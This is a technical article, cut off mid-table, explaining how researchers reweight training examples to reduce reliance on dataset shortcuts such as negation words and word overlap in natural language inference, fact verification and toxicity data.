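# Reweighting training examples against known shortcuts in language data: methods and practical limits

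## Negation words and other shortcuts in language data

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the correct label in a model's training data but does not predict it reliably elsewhere. Papers also call it a bias, an artifact or a spurious correlation. Language datasets contain many shortcuts, and the best known is the word "not". One remedy is reweighting, in which a researcher estimates how well the shortcut alone predicts each example's label, then gives the easily predicted examples less weight in training. Most experiments with reweighting date from 2019 to 2023 and used models about the size of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, whose common version has roughly 100 million parameters.

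Most of that work is based on natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. One premise in the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from it, so the label is entailment. The hypothesis that the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family is neutral, because it may or may not be true. The hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is labelled contradiction.

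Fact verification is a similar task, in which a system checks a claim against evidence. Most shortcut research on this task uses the *FEVER* dataset (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, then labelled each claim in a separate step as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it requires two Wikipedia sentences, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that gives the county's population rank.

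### How annotators leave clues

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) recruited about 2,500 online workers to write the hypotheses for SNLI, the dataset presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. A worker read a photo's caption without seeing the photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs with nearly equal numbers of each label. The later MultiNLI (MNLI) dataset used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

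Workers who have to write false sentences all day soon find that negation is a quick way to do it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ranked words by how much more often they occur with a label than chance would predict. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Workers also made true sentences by swapping "dog" for "animal" or a beach for "outdoors", and neutral ones by adding a cause or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged these swaps, since their example answer for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

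Some of these words predict the label perfectly in the training data. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in SNLI's training hypotheses, all of them in contradictions. Words unrelated to negation can also be shortcuts. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that three of the ten words most typical of contradictions refer to sleeping. Photo captions mostly describe people doing something, so a worker can contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person is asleep.

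In annotation trials for FEVER, Thorne and colleagues noticed that most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so they redesigned the interface to highlight any altered claim that contained the word. Even so, in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that phrases such as "did not" and "failed to" were still closely tied to the refuted label.

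The shortcuts in a dataset depend partly on who wrote its sentences. *IndoNLI* (2021) compares Indonesian hypotheses written by lay writers with those written by experts. The three words most typical of contradiction were all negations in the lay data, compared with one of three in the expert data. Text written by language models has its own shortcuts. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), an opening "There" predicts entailment in model-written NLI data but not in SNLI, and classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses transfer well to another's, which suggests that different language models produce the same patterns.

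### Withholding half of the input

Researchers can measure how much such clues reveal about the label by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier cannot perform inference, so any accuracy beyond that of always guessing the most common label must come from the hypothesis. Román Jaimes repeated this test in December 2025 with ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model. Its accuracy on SNLI was 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Earlier classifiers with quite different designs had similar hypothesis-only accuracy, as did a BERT model that read FEVER's claims without any evidence.

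| Dataset | Classifier, given one input only | Accuracy | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Word and word-pair counts (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | Recurrent network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | ELECTRA-Small (Román Jaimes) | 61.6% | 33.3% |
| MNLI (same genres as training) | Word and word-pair counts (Gururangan and colleagues) | 53.9% | 35.4% |
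| FEVER | BERT (Schuster and colleagues) | 61.7% | 33.3% |

The leak does not appear in every dataset. Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses on request. A correct guess also does not always depend on a shortcut. In one of the ten datasets, a model could judge "Experts were sentient" true from ordinary knowledge of experts. Schuster and colleagues tried to separate shortcuts from such knowledge on FEVER by replacing pretrained word vectors, which carry some knowledge of the world, with random ones. Claim-only accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so most of the leak there seems to come from the wording of the training claims.

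Dataset builders still check for shortcuts by testing models without the premise. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, two models with 27 billion parameters had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 21% and 29% in this test, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

The test shows which shortcuts a dataset contains, not whether a model uses them. Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% likely rests on spurious correlations. The figures don't establish this, because a model that sees both sentences could in principle reach the same answers by comparing them.

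### Word overlap

A negation word appears in one sentence, but the other standard shortcut, word overlap, depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect it. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) defines overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Like negation, this shortcut comes from workers' habits, because deleting words from a caption is an easy way to write a true sentence. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones.

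A model that equates word overlap with entailment will correctly predict that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it will wrongly predict that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails it too. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs with full overlap. It got 99.7% of the entailed pairs right and 13.3% of the others. The effect is surprisingly narrow, since accuracy on the non-entailed pairs was 83.0% when 80% or more of the words, but not all of them, overlapped.

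### Why ordinary training picks up the shortcut

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Ordinary training changes the model's parameters in small steps so as to lower the average of this loss over all $n$ training examples:

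$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the input and $y_i$ its correct label. Every example has the same weight, so a pattern that holds for most of them lowers the average whether or not it has anything to do with the task.

Word overlap counts show how strongly a shortcut can predict the label. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 MNLI training pairs in which full overlap goes with entailment and 261 in which it does not. The 261 are counterexamples, meaning that they contain the shortcut feature but have a label other than the one it suggests. A model that uses only the presence of full overlap to choose between entailment and non-entailment minimizes its average loss by giving entailment a probability of 2,158/2,419, or 0.89. Its loss is then 0.11 on each supporting pair and 2.23 on each counterexample. The average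 is 0.34, about half the 0.69 it would get by giving both labels equal probability.

The 2,419 pairs make up about 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, so a model that went on to master them all would lower its average loss by only about 0.002. This arithmetic leaves out the many other features a real model can use, but it illustrates McCoy and colleagues' point that the loss gives little incentive to learn more than the heuristic.

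The 261 counterexamples do less to discourage the overlap rule than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can fit those by learning another shortcut, that a negation missing from the hypothesis signals contradiction, and still apply the overlap rule everywhere else.

### A change of distribution

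These shortcuts raise in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on test data collected from the same workers under the same instructions as the training data, but they can cause errors on sentences from other sources. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, give the example of a model that takes "I love dogs" to contradict "I don't love cats".

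They state the problem as a difference between two probability distributions, $P$ for the training data and $Q$ for the data on which the model has to work. Write $s$ for the shortcut feature, such as the presence of "not", and $y$ for the label. Then

$$P(s) = Q(s), \qquad P(y \mid s) \neq Q(y \mid s).$$

The feature stays as common as before, but its relation to the label changes. People outside the annotation project use "not" about as often as the workers did, but they don't use it to create contradictions. He and colleagues also assume that the rest of the input, which carries the actual meaning, keeps its relation to the label and is independent of the shortcut given the label. The independence assumption is a simplification, because "not" is part of the meaning of real sentences.

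For the same reason, deleting the feature does not solve the problem. Removing "not" from a sentence changes its meaning. The problem is the association between the feature and the labels, which reweighting the examples can, at least in theory, change without altering the text. He et al. add that good performance on $Q$ is impossible without some information about $Q$ or about which feature is suspect.

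### Test sets on which the shortcut fails

Researchers use challenge sets to find out whether a model relies on a shortcut. These are test sets built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers or no information. Three challenge sets recur throughout the research on reweighting.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test whether models rely on word overlap. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of thirty sentence templates, using a controlled vocabulary. In every pair the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but in half of the pairs the premise does not entail it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Some templates take the hypothesis from an unbroken sequence of words in the premise ("The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced") and others from a complete clause ("The artist slept" from "If the artist slept,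 the actor ran"). HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50%. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailed pairs, and BERT misclassified every pair that swaps subject and object. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, and online workers 76%, with errors spread evenly over both labels. *UNMASK* (2026) reran ordinary training with similar results. BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on its non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, the last figure with a spread of nearly ten points between runs.

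Gururangan and colleagues built the SNLI and MNLI hard sets to address clues in the hypothesis, keeping only the existing test items that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. For the two dogs running through a field, the hard set would include an entailed hypothesis such as "The dogs are not asleep" if the classifier took "not" as a sign of contradiction. The best of three NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that gap may come from items that are difficult or mislabelled for other reasons, since the classifier's errors only roughly identify hypotheses that don't reveal the label.

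FEVER Symmetric removes this clue. Schuster and colleagues started from pairs such as the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" with evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there. They then wrote a second pair with the same label but opposite facts, matching the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" with invented evidence that he never went. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs creates two more, both refuted. Each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so "did not" does not predict the label, and a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. The set has 956 pairs. BERT, trained on FEVER with standard training, scored 86.2% on supported and refuted claims from the original development data and 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

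Researchers disagree about how far example weights can close such gaps. Schuster and colleagues, like He and colleagues, hold that once someone can name the shortcut, reweighting the training examples makes a model more accurate where the shortcut fails. A second group holds that nobody has to name it, because the examples that a simple model never learns, or learns and then forgets, show which cases matter. One of the methods that Rajaee and colleagues tested works this way. Sceptics hold that weights cannot remove a shortcut at all. Gururangan and colleagues supplied an early argument for this view. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a new clue.

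## Weights computed from word counts

Once researchers have identified a shortcut, they can compute example weights from counts alone. They measure the share of examples in which the feature occurs with each label, decide what that share should be, and multiply each example's loss by the target share divided by the measured share. Statisticians call this ratio an importance weight. Survey researchers use the same idea to correct for overrepresented groups. If pensioners' share of a survey is twice their share of the population, each pensioner's answers are given a weight of one half.

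### Deriving the weight

As before, $P$ is the distribution of the training data and $Q$ the one on which the model has to work. Write $L(x,y)$ for the model's loss on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The average loss on $Q$ is a sum over all possible examples. Multiplying and dividing each term by $P(x,y)$ turns it into an average over the training distribution:

$$\sum_{x,y} Q(x,y)\,L(x,y) \;=\; \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,L(x,y)$$

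The fraction on the right is the importance weight $w$. Multiplying each example's loss by $w$ therefore lets a researcher who has only examples from $P$ estimate the loss on $Q$ and train a model to lower it.

Nobody can compute the fraction in this form, because it requires the probability of every possible pair of sentences. The shortcut feature $s$ makes the problem manageable. Since $s$ is part of the input, the probability of an example has three factors:

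$$P(x,y) = P(s)\,P(y\mid s)\,P(x\mid s,y)$$

The first is how common the feature is, the second how often each label goes with it, and the third covers everything else about the input. $Q$ has the same three factors. If the two distributions differ only in the second, the others cancel, which leaves

$$w = \frac{Q(y\mid s)}{P(y\mid s)}.$$

The usual target is a distribution in which the label is independent of the feature. If all $K$ labels are also equally common in that distribution, the weight is $(1/K)/P(y\mid s)$. Examples whose label occurs unusually often with the feature get weights below 1, and examples with rare combinations get weights above 1.

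### What has to be true

The derivation requires the training data to be representative of $Q$ among examples that share both a label and a feature value. This condition is weaker than the independence He and colleagues assumed, but it can still fail. If the few entailed sentences with "nobody" in a dataset are mostly annotators' mistakes, a larger weight makes those mistakes count for more.

It also requires at least one training example of every combination that occurs in $Q$. The phrase "nobody is" doesn't meet this requirement in SNLI's training hypotheses, where Román Jaimes found that it occurs only in contradictions. Weights can't balance the phrase across the three labels because two of them have no examples containing it.

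The remaining condition, that the feature is equally common in $P$ and $Q$, matters less. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, derived the same weight for datasets of abusive comments, in which identity words such as "gay" are a shortcut to the label "toxic". They assumed an ideal distribution in which these words are independent of toxicity, and a biased dataset formed by keeping or discarding each comment with a probability that depends only on its label and its identity words. If this selection also changes how common the words are, the weights are wrong by a factor of $P(s)/Q(s)$. That factor is the same for every label, so the weighted data still have the right label probabilities for each input. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model would learn the same predictions as it would with the correct weights.

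Researchers can estimate $P(y\mid s)$ from word counts, but they have to choose $Q(y\mid s)$. Zhang and colleagues set it to each label's overall frequency in the training data, so that all examples would get equal weights in a dataset without the shortcut. In one of their datasets, 9.6% of all comments are toxic, compared with 57.4% of the 868 comments that contain "gay". If the weights accounted only for that word, a toxic comment containing it would get a weight of 0.096/0.574, or 0.17, and a non-toxic one would get 0.904/0.426, or 2.12.

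### "Nobody" in SNLI

Weights become much larger when a word almost always goes with one label. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted the SNLI training examples with "nobody" anywhere in the premise or hypothesis, and found 2,368 contradictions and 13 examples with other labels. The figures that follow are an illustrative calculation from those two counts, with the 13 split evenly between entailment and neutral, and are not results from their experiments.

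The share of contradictions is 2,368/2,381, or 0.995. With a uniform target over three labels, each contradiction gets a weight of (1/3)/0.995, or 0.34, and each of the other 13 examples gets about 122. One counterexample then counts as much as 364 contradictions, and the 13 together make up two thirds of the total weight.

This removes the reward for using the word as a shortcut. Before weighting, a model given only "nobody" could reach an average cross-entropy loss of 0.04 on these examples by nearly always predicting contradiction. After weighting, its best option is to give each label a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.10. To get a lower loss, the model needs information from the rest of the sentences. Most of the weight is on 13 examples.

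### How much data the weights leave

Effective sample size measures this concentration. It estimates how many equally weighted examples from the target distribution would be worth as much as the weighted ones, and its usual formula is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The result is $N$ when all $N$ weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight. For the "nobody" examples it falls from 2,381 to about 29.

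More contradictions would not help. If $n_y$ examples contain the feature and have label $y$, the weights for a uniform target give an effective sample size of

$$\frac{K^2}{\sum_y 1/n_y},$$

which depends almost entirely on the rarest labels. Another million contradictions with "nobody" would leave the figure at 29. Thirteen more counterexamples would double it.

The downside of reweighting is far smaller for other shortcuts. The table shows the same calculation for two examples. The first is the MNLI pairs with full word overlap, labeled entailment or non-entailment. The second is the comments that contain "gay", using the target Zhang and colleagues chose.

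| Feature | Examples with the suggested label | Counterexamples | Weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" (SNLI) | 2,368 | 13 | 0.34 and 122 | 2,381 → 29 |
| Full word overlap (MNLI) | 2,158 | 261 | 0.56 and 4.63 | 2,419 → 931 |
| "gay" (toxic comments) | 498 | 370 | 0.17 and 2.12 | 868 → 449 |

A few heavily weighted examples can also reduce the effective size of a whole dataset. If every other SNLI training example keeps a weight of 1, the 13 counterexamples to "nobody" reduce the training set's effective size from 549,367 to about 407,000.

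The formula measures how concentrated the weights are and doesn't predict a model's accuracy. It comes from Monte Carlo simulation, where researchers estimate averages from random samples. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) showed that its derivation relies on a series of approximations and concluded that it poorly approximates the quantity it is meant to estimate. The formula depends only on the weights, so a hundred copies of one sentence count as a hundred examples. That could matter here, because SNLI workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, and some of the 13 may share a premise. In *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, Martino and Elvira (2026) still describe the formula as the most common choice, but quite a rough approximation.

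Large weights are a known problem elsewhere in statistics. *Stratified Learning* reviews earlier findings that importance weights can greatly increase variance, so that results depend heavily on which examples were sampled, and that large weights make predictions less reliable. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), a large portion of existing work assumes that the density ratio used as the weight either has an upper limit or is known exactly. Both assumptions are doubtful for word shortcuts, because researchers must estimate the weights, and the weights grow without limit as counterexamples become rarer.

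### Balancing every phrase in FEVER

A real claim contains many phrases, which may point to different labels. In FEVER, "did not" suggests that a claim is refuted and "at least" suggests that it is supported. A refuted claim that contains both follows the first shortcut and is a counterexample to the second, but it can have only one weight. Schuster and colleagues therefore used an optimizer to find weights that balance all the phrases together.

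They began by looking for phrases that give the label away. The simplest measure is the share $p(l\mid w)$ of a phrase's occurrences that have label $l$, but it favours rare phrases. Any phrase that occurs once has a share of 100% for some label. They used local mutual information instead, which multiplies the strength of the association by how often the combination occurs:

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

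A phrase scores highly only if it is common and closely tied to the label. "Yet to" is more closely tied to refuted claims than "did not" (0.90 compared with 0.83), but it scores about half as high because it is less common.

The ranking shows where the problem lies, but it does not select the phrases to correct. The optimizer works on every phrase in the vocabulary of the claims. It gives each training example $i$ an extra weight $\alpha_i$, which is always positive, and calculates for each phrase $j$ the weighted share of its examples that have label $c$:

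$$r_j(c) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, j \text{ in claim } i,\; y_i = c}\,(1+\alpha_i)}{\sum_{i:\, j \text{ in claim } i}\,(1+\alpha_i)}$$

Without extra weights this is the ordinary share $p(c\mid w)$. The optimizer then looks for the values of $\alpha$ that minimize

$$\sum_j \max_c\, r_j(c) + \lambda\,\lVert \alpha \rVert_2.$$

The first term adds up each phrase's share for its most common label. With three labels that share cannot fall below one third, its value when the phrase reveals nothing. The second term penalizes large extra weights, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. Once the optimizer has finished, the weights stay fixed, and the main model trains on the loss

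$$\sum_i (1+\alpha_i)\,L(x_i,y_i).$$

Because no weight is below 1, this method balances a phrase only by raising the weights of its counterexamples. Suppose that "did not" were the only phrase and occurred in 100 claims, 83 of them refuted and 17 split evenly between the other two labels. Without the penalty, each of the 17 would need a weight of about 9.8. Importance weights would have the same ratio, with 0.40 for the refuted claims and 3.92 for the others. However, importance weights still add up to 100, while this method's weights add up to 249, giving claims with "did not" about two and a half times their former influence on training. By Zhang and colleagues' argument about $P(s)$, that should not change what a model learns from unlimited data, but it may with limited data.

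The weights worked as Schuster and colleagues intended, lowering the refuted share of "did not" from 0.83 to 0.35 and that of "yet to" from 0.90 to 0.33. The share for "to be", which has no obvious connection to negation, also fell, from 0.50 to 0.30. Schuster and colleagues then trained BERT and ESIM, an older recurrent network without BERT's pretraining, with and without the weights. The table gives the models' accuracy on supported and refuted claims from the original development set and on the newly written pairs of FEVER Symmetric.

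| Model | Development set, ordinary | Development set, weighted | New pairs, ordinary | New pairs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 84.6% | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 76.0% | 55.9% | 59.3% |

Both models improved by more than three points on the new pairs. A successful correction should lower scores somewhat on the development set, because the claims there contain the same give-away phrases as the training data. ESIM's score fell more on the development set than it rose on the new pairs.

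The weights recovered only 3.3 of the 27.9 points that BERT's accuracy fell between the development set and the new Symmetric pairs. The test leaves room for a much larger gain, since two people who labelled 285 of the pairs agreed with the dataset's labels 94% of the time. The set has fewer than a thousand pairs, so 3.3 points is only about thirty answers, and Schuster and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. ESIM's similar gain makes chance a less likely explanation.

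The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the shortcut. Of FEVER's training claims, 55% are supported and 20% are refuted, but the optimizer adjusts the weights toward equal label shares for every phrase. This also corrects part of the overall label imbalance, which could itself affect accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims.

Serrano and colleagues later set weights for thousands of words at once, and other researchers have tried Schuster and colleagues' weights on hate speech.

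### Shortcuts in how often a sentence occurs

Counts can also reveal shortcuts that no reader of the sentences would notice. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, studied QuoraQP, a dataset of question pairs from Quora where the task is to decide whether the two questions are duplicates. They trained a classifier on three numbers for each pair: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second does, and how many other questions the dataset pairs with both. The classifier was right 79.6% of the time without using any of the questions' text, compared with 50% for guessing.

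Question frequency probably predicts the label because of how Quora built the dataset. Its first sample contained too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, some of them pairs of related questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added questions occur only a few times each. If so, a pair of frequent questions is probably a duplicate, while a frequent question paired with a rare one probably is not.

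A model that reads only the text can pick this up indirectly, by learning which questions are frequent. In a test for this effect, a recurrent network trained on QuoraQP was given 517,970 distinct questions, each paired with itself. The network labeled about one in ten of these pairs non-duplicates, and it gave lower scores to questions that occurred only once in the dataset.

Their correction starts from an imagined neutral distribution in which the three counts, written $l$, say nothing about the label. For each pair drawn from it, the dataset's builders intend to include either a duplicate or a non-duplicate, and they discard the pair if its label does not match. Write $S$ for the intended label. If $l$ determines the probability of each intention, the weight for a pair with label $y$ is

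$$w = \frac{1}{P(S=y\mid l)}.$$

This is inverse-probability weighting, in which a pair that had a one-in-ten chance of entering the dataset stands for ten such pairs. When both labels are equally common in the neutral distribution, $P(S=y\mid l)$ equals the share of label $y$ among the dataset's pairs with those counts. The formula then gives the importance weight for a uniform target, up to a constant factor.

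There are too many combinations of the three counts for a simple tally, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the shares with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. They divided the data into 100 parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the other 99, because a classifier that had already seen a pair's label might reproduce it, making the estimated probability too high and the weight too low.

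After scaling to an average of 1, the weights ranged from 0.51 to 4,953.17. The heaviest pair carried more than 1% of the total weight of the roughly 384,000 training pairs. Multiplying the loss by these weights would make training unstable, because one example could outweigh the rest of its batch. Instead, examples were drawn for each batch with probabilities proportional to their weights. This has the same effect on average without the instability, though the network trains on the heaviest pairs repeatedly.

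| Test data | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| QuoraQP test set | 83.97% | 82.90% |
| QuoraQP test set, with weights | 78.76% | 80.11% |
| Questions paired with themselves | 89.46% | 92.62% |
| MSRP (paraphrases) | 51.94% | 56.77% |
| SICK (sentence similarity) | 64.95% | 66.05% |

All figures are averages over ten runs. The weighted network lost about a point on the original test set and did better on all the others. The two outside datasets are the more persuasive evidence, because their pairs were not selected the way Quora's were. However, the gain of nearly five points on MSRP is less impressive than it looks, since always guessing the most common label gives 66.5% on its standard test set. A network that simply called more pairs duplicates would also have improved on the identical questions, but that explanation is less likely because Zhang and colleagues kept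 the total weights of the two labels in their original proportion.

As the second row shows, the weights can also be applied to the test set. This lowers the accuracy of the classifier that sees only the counts from 79.6% to 54.4%, so the shortcut no longer helps much on the test. That accuracy is still above the 51.6% from always guessing the more common label. The paper attributes the gap to errors in the estimated probabilities, since a tiny error in a probability near zero produces a very large error in its inverse.

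In later work on toxic comments, Zhang and colleagues compared weighting with collecting more data. For each of 50 identity words, they measured how far the false-positive rate on simple template sentences differed from the overall rate, then added up the differences. For models trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the total was 7.41 with ordinary training, 5.29 after adding 4,620 comments chosen to balance the words, and 4.80 with weights, which required no new comments. Overall performance on the original test set hardly changed.

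### When the feature is a whole sentence

In natural language inference the suspected feature can be the entire hypothesis, and most hypotheses occur too rarely to count. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019), the same group kept the formula and replaced the counts with a classifier's estimate. They trained BERT on hypotheses alone, obtained $P(y\mid h)$ for each hypothesis $h$ by predicting one tenth of the data at a time, and limited the weights with a smoothing term $\varepsilon$:

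$$w = \frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P(y\mid h)+\varepsilon}$$

Before scaling, no weight can exceed 100 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, or 10 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For the "nobody" counts, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would raise the effective sample size from 29 to about 140. But the 13 counterexamples would carry 30% of the weight instead of two thirds, so the word would still predict contradiction.

They trained a pre-BERT NLI model on SNLI with several values of $\varepsilon$. They tested it on SNLI's test set and its hard subset, and also on SICK and JOCI, two datasets in which people labelled existing sentence pairs instead of writing hypotheses themselves.

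| Training | SNLI test | SNLI hard | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.98% | 73.81% | 52.07% | 45.63% |
| Weighted, ε = 0 | 76.61% | 74.36% | 52.63% | 44.15% |
| Weighted, ε = 0.01 | 78.94% | 75.38% | 52.68% | 46.19% |
| Weighted, ε = 0.1 | 83.57% | 76.02% | 53.45% | 47.84% |

Among the weighted runs, the one with the mildest weights did best on every test, but it left much of the shortcut in place. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on its weighted data still separated SNLI's labels with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 under ordinary training and 0.5 for chance. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortcut was almost gone (an AUC of 0.53), but the main model was less accurate. The results are somewhat erratic. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.001$ did worse than no smoothing on all four tests, so differences of a point or less mean little.

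On MNLI, no setting improved accuracy on the hard examples. The largest gain was on JOCI, from 41.2% to 48.8%, because clues learned from MNLI hypotheses do worse than chance at predicting JOCI labels.

A classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses had an AUC of 0.625 on SICK, although nobody had written SICK's sentences to fit a label. Some of the association between wording and label therefore carries over to data collected differently, and a choice of $Q$ that removes all of it may remove an association that occurs naturally. Zhang and colleagues left open whether such patterns are partly natural or should not exist at all.

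## Weights computed from a model of the shortcut

A classifier's estimate can also replace word counts for shortcuts besides whole hypotheses, including those that can't be detected from a single word or sentence, such as word overlap. This classifier, called a bias-only model, is given only the suspected shortcut as input. Its predictions determine how much the main model, the one people will use, learns from each example.

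Three groups developed versions of this method at about the same time: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*; Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*; and He and colleagues.

### Building a bias-only model

The model's input determines which shortcut it captures. He and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on hypotheses alone to capture clues in the hypothesis. Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier to capture word overlap, using five features of each pair: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all of its words occur there, what percentage of them do, and the average and maximum distance between the two sentences' word vectors. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues added a feature for whether the hypothesis is a complete branch of the premise's parse tree. Another model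 by He and colleagues uses the shared words, the words found only in the hypothesis, the difference in length, and a flag for "not" or "n't".

Models meant to capture only a shortcut can still be fairly accurate. On SNLI's test set, the hypothesis-only model classified 61.8% of pairs correctly, He and colleagues' handcrafted model 76.7%, and a bag-of-words model, which reads both sentences but ignores word order, 81.2%. The words in two sentences convey much of their meaning in any order, so a bag-of-words model has probably learned part of the task as well as the shortcut.

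The bias probability $b$ of a training example is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. Suppose the model gives "Nobody is sleeping" a probability of 0.94 for contradiction and 0.03 for each of the other labels. Then $b$ is 0.94 if the pair is a contradiction and 0.03 if it is an entailment.

Clark and colleagues, like He and colleagues, train the bias-only model first and then freeze it. Zhang and colleagues hold out data to guard against memorized labels, but Clark and colleagues consider most bias-only models too simple for memorization to matter. When training the overlap classifier, they give entailment and non-entailment equal total weight so that $b$ measures overlap and not label frequency.

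Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models at the same time, with the bias-only model attached to the main one. They keep the bias-only model's loss from changing any shared parameters, because the main model would otherwise learn the shortcut through them.

### From bias probability to weight

The simplest weight is $1-b$, which Clark and colleagues used as a baseline for their own methods. A contradiction example with the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping" would get a weight of 0.06, and an entailment example with the same hypothesis would get 0.97. No weight exceeds 1, so the method balances a shortcut by reducing the weight of examples that follow it. Importance weighting mostly increases the weight of counterexamples instead. For example, it multiplies the weight of the 13 counterexamples to "nobody" by 122.

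Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise this weight to a power $\gamma$ and call the result debiased focal loss:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-b_i)^{\gamma}\,\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy, and $\gamma=1$ gives Clark and colleagues' weight. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used $\gamma=2$ in their main experiments. The formula printed in their paper omits the minus sign, and training with it as printed would make the model worse.

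Ordinary focal loss has the same form but uses the main model's own probability for the correct label:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(y_i\mid x_i)\bigr)^{\gamma}\,\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Focal loss gives less weight to examples the main model already predicts well, whether or not the model relies on the shortcut. If it predicts two contradictions equally well, they get equal weights, even if only one contains the shortcut word "nobody". Debiased focal loss gives them different weights because it uses the shortcut model's predictions instead of the main model's.

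### Three weights on the same data

Suppose a negation word occurs in 100 examples, of which 90 are contradictions and five have each of the other two labels. If the bias-only model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies, then $b$ is 0.90 for the contradictions and 0.05 for the rest. The table shows the contradictions' remaining share of the total weight. The calculation is illustrative and does not come from any of the papers.

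| Weighting | Each contradiction | Each other example | Contradictions' share of the weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 90% | 100 |
| Importance weights | 0.37 | 6.67 | 33% | 22 |
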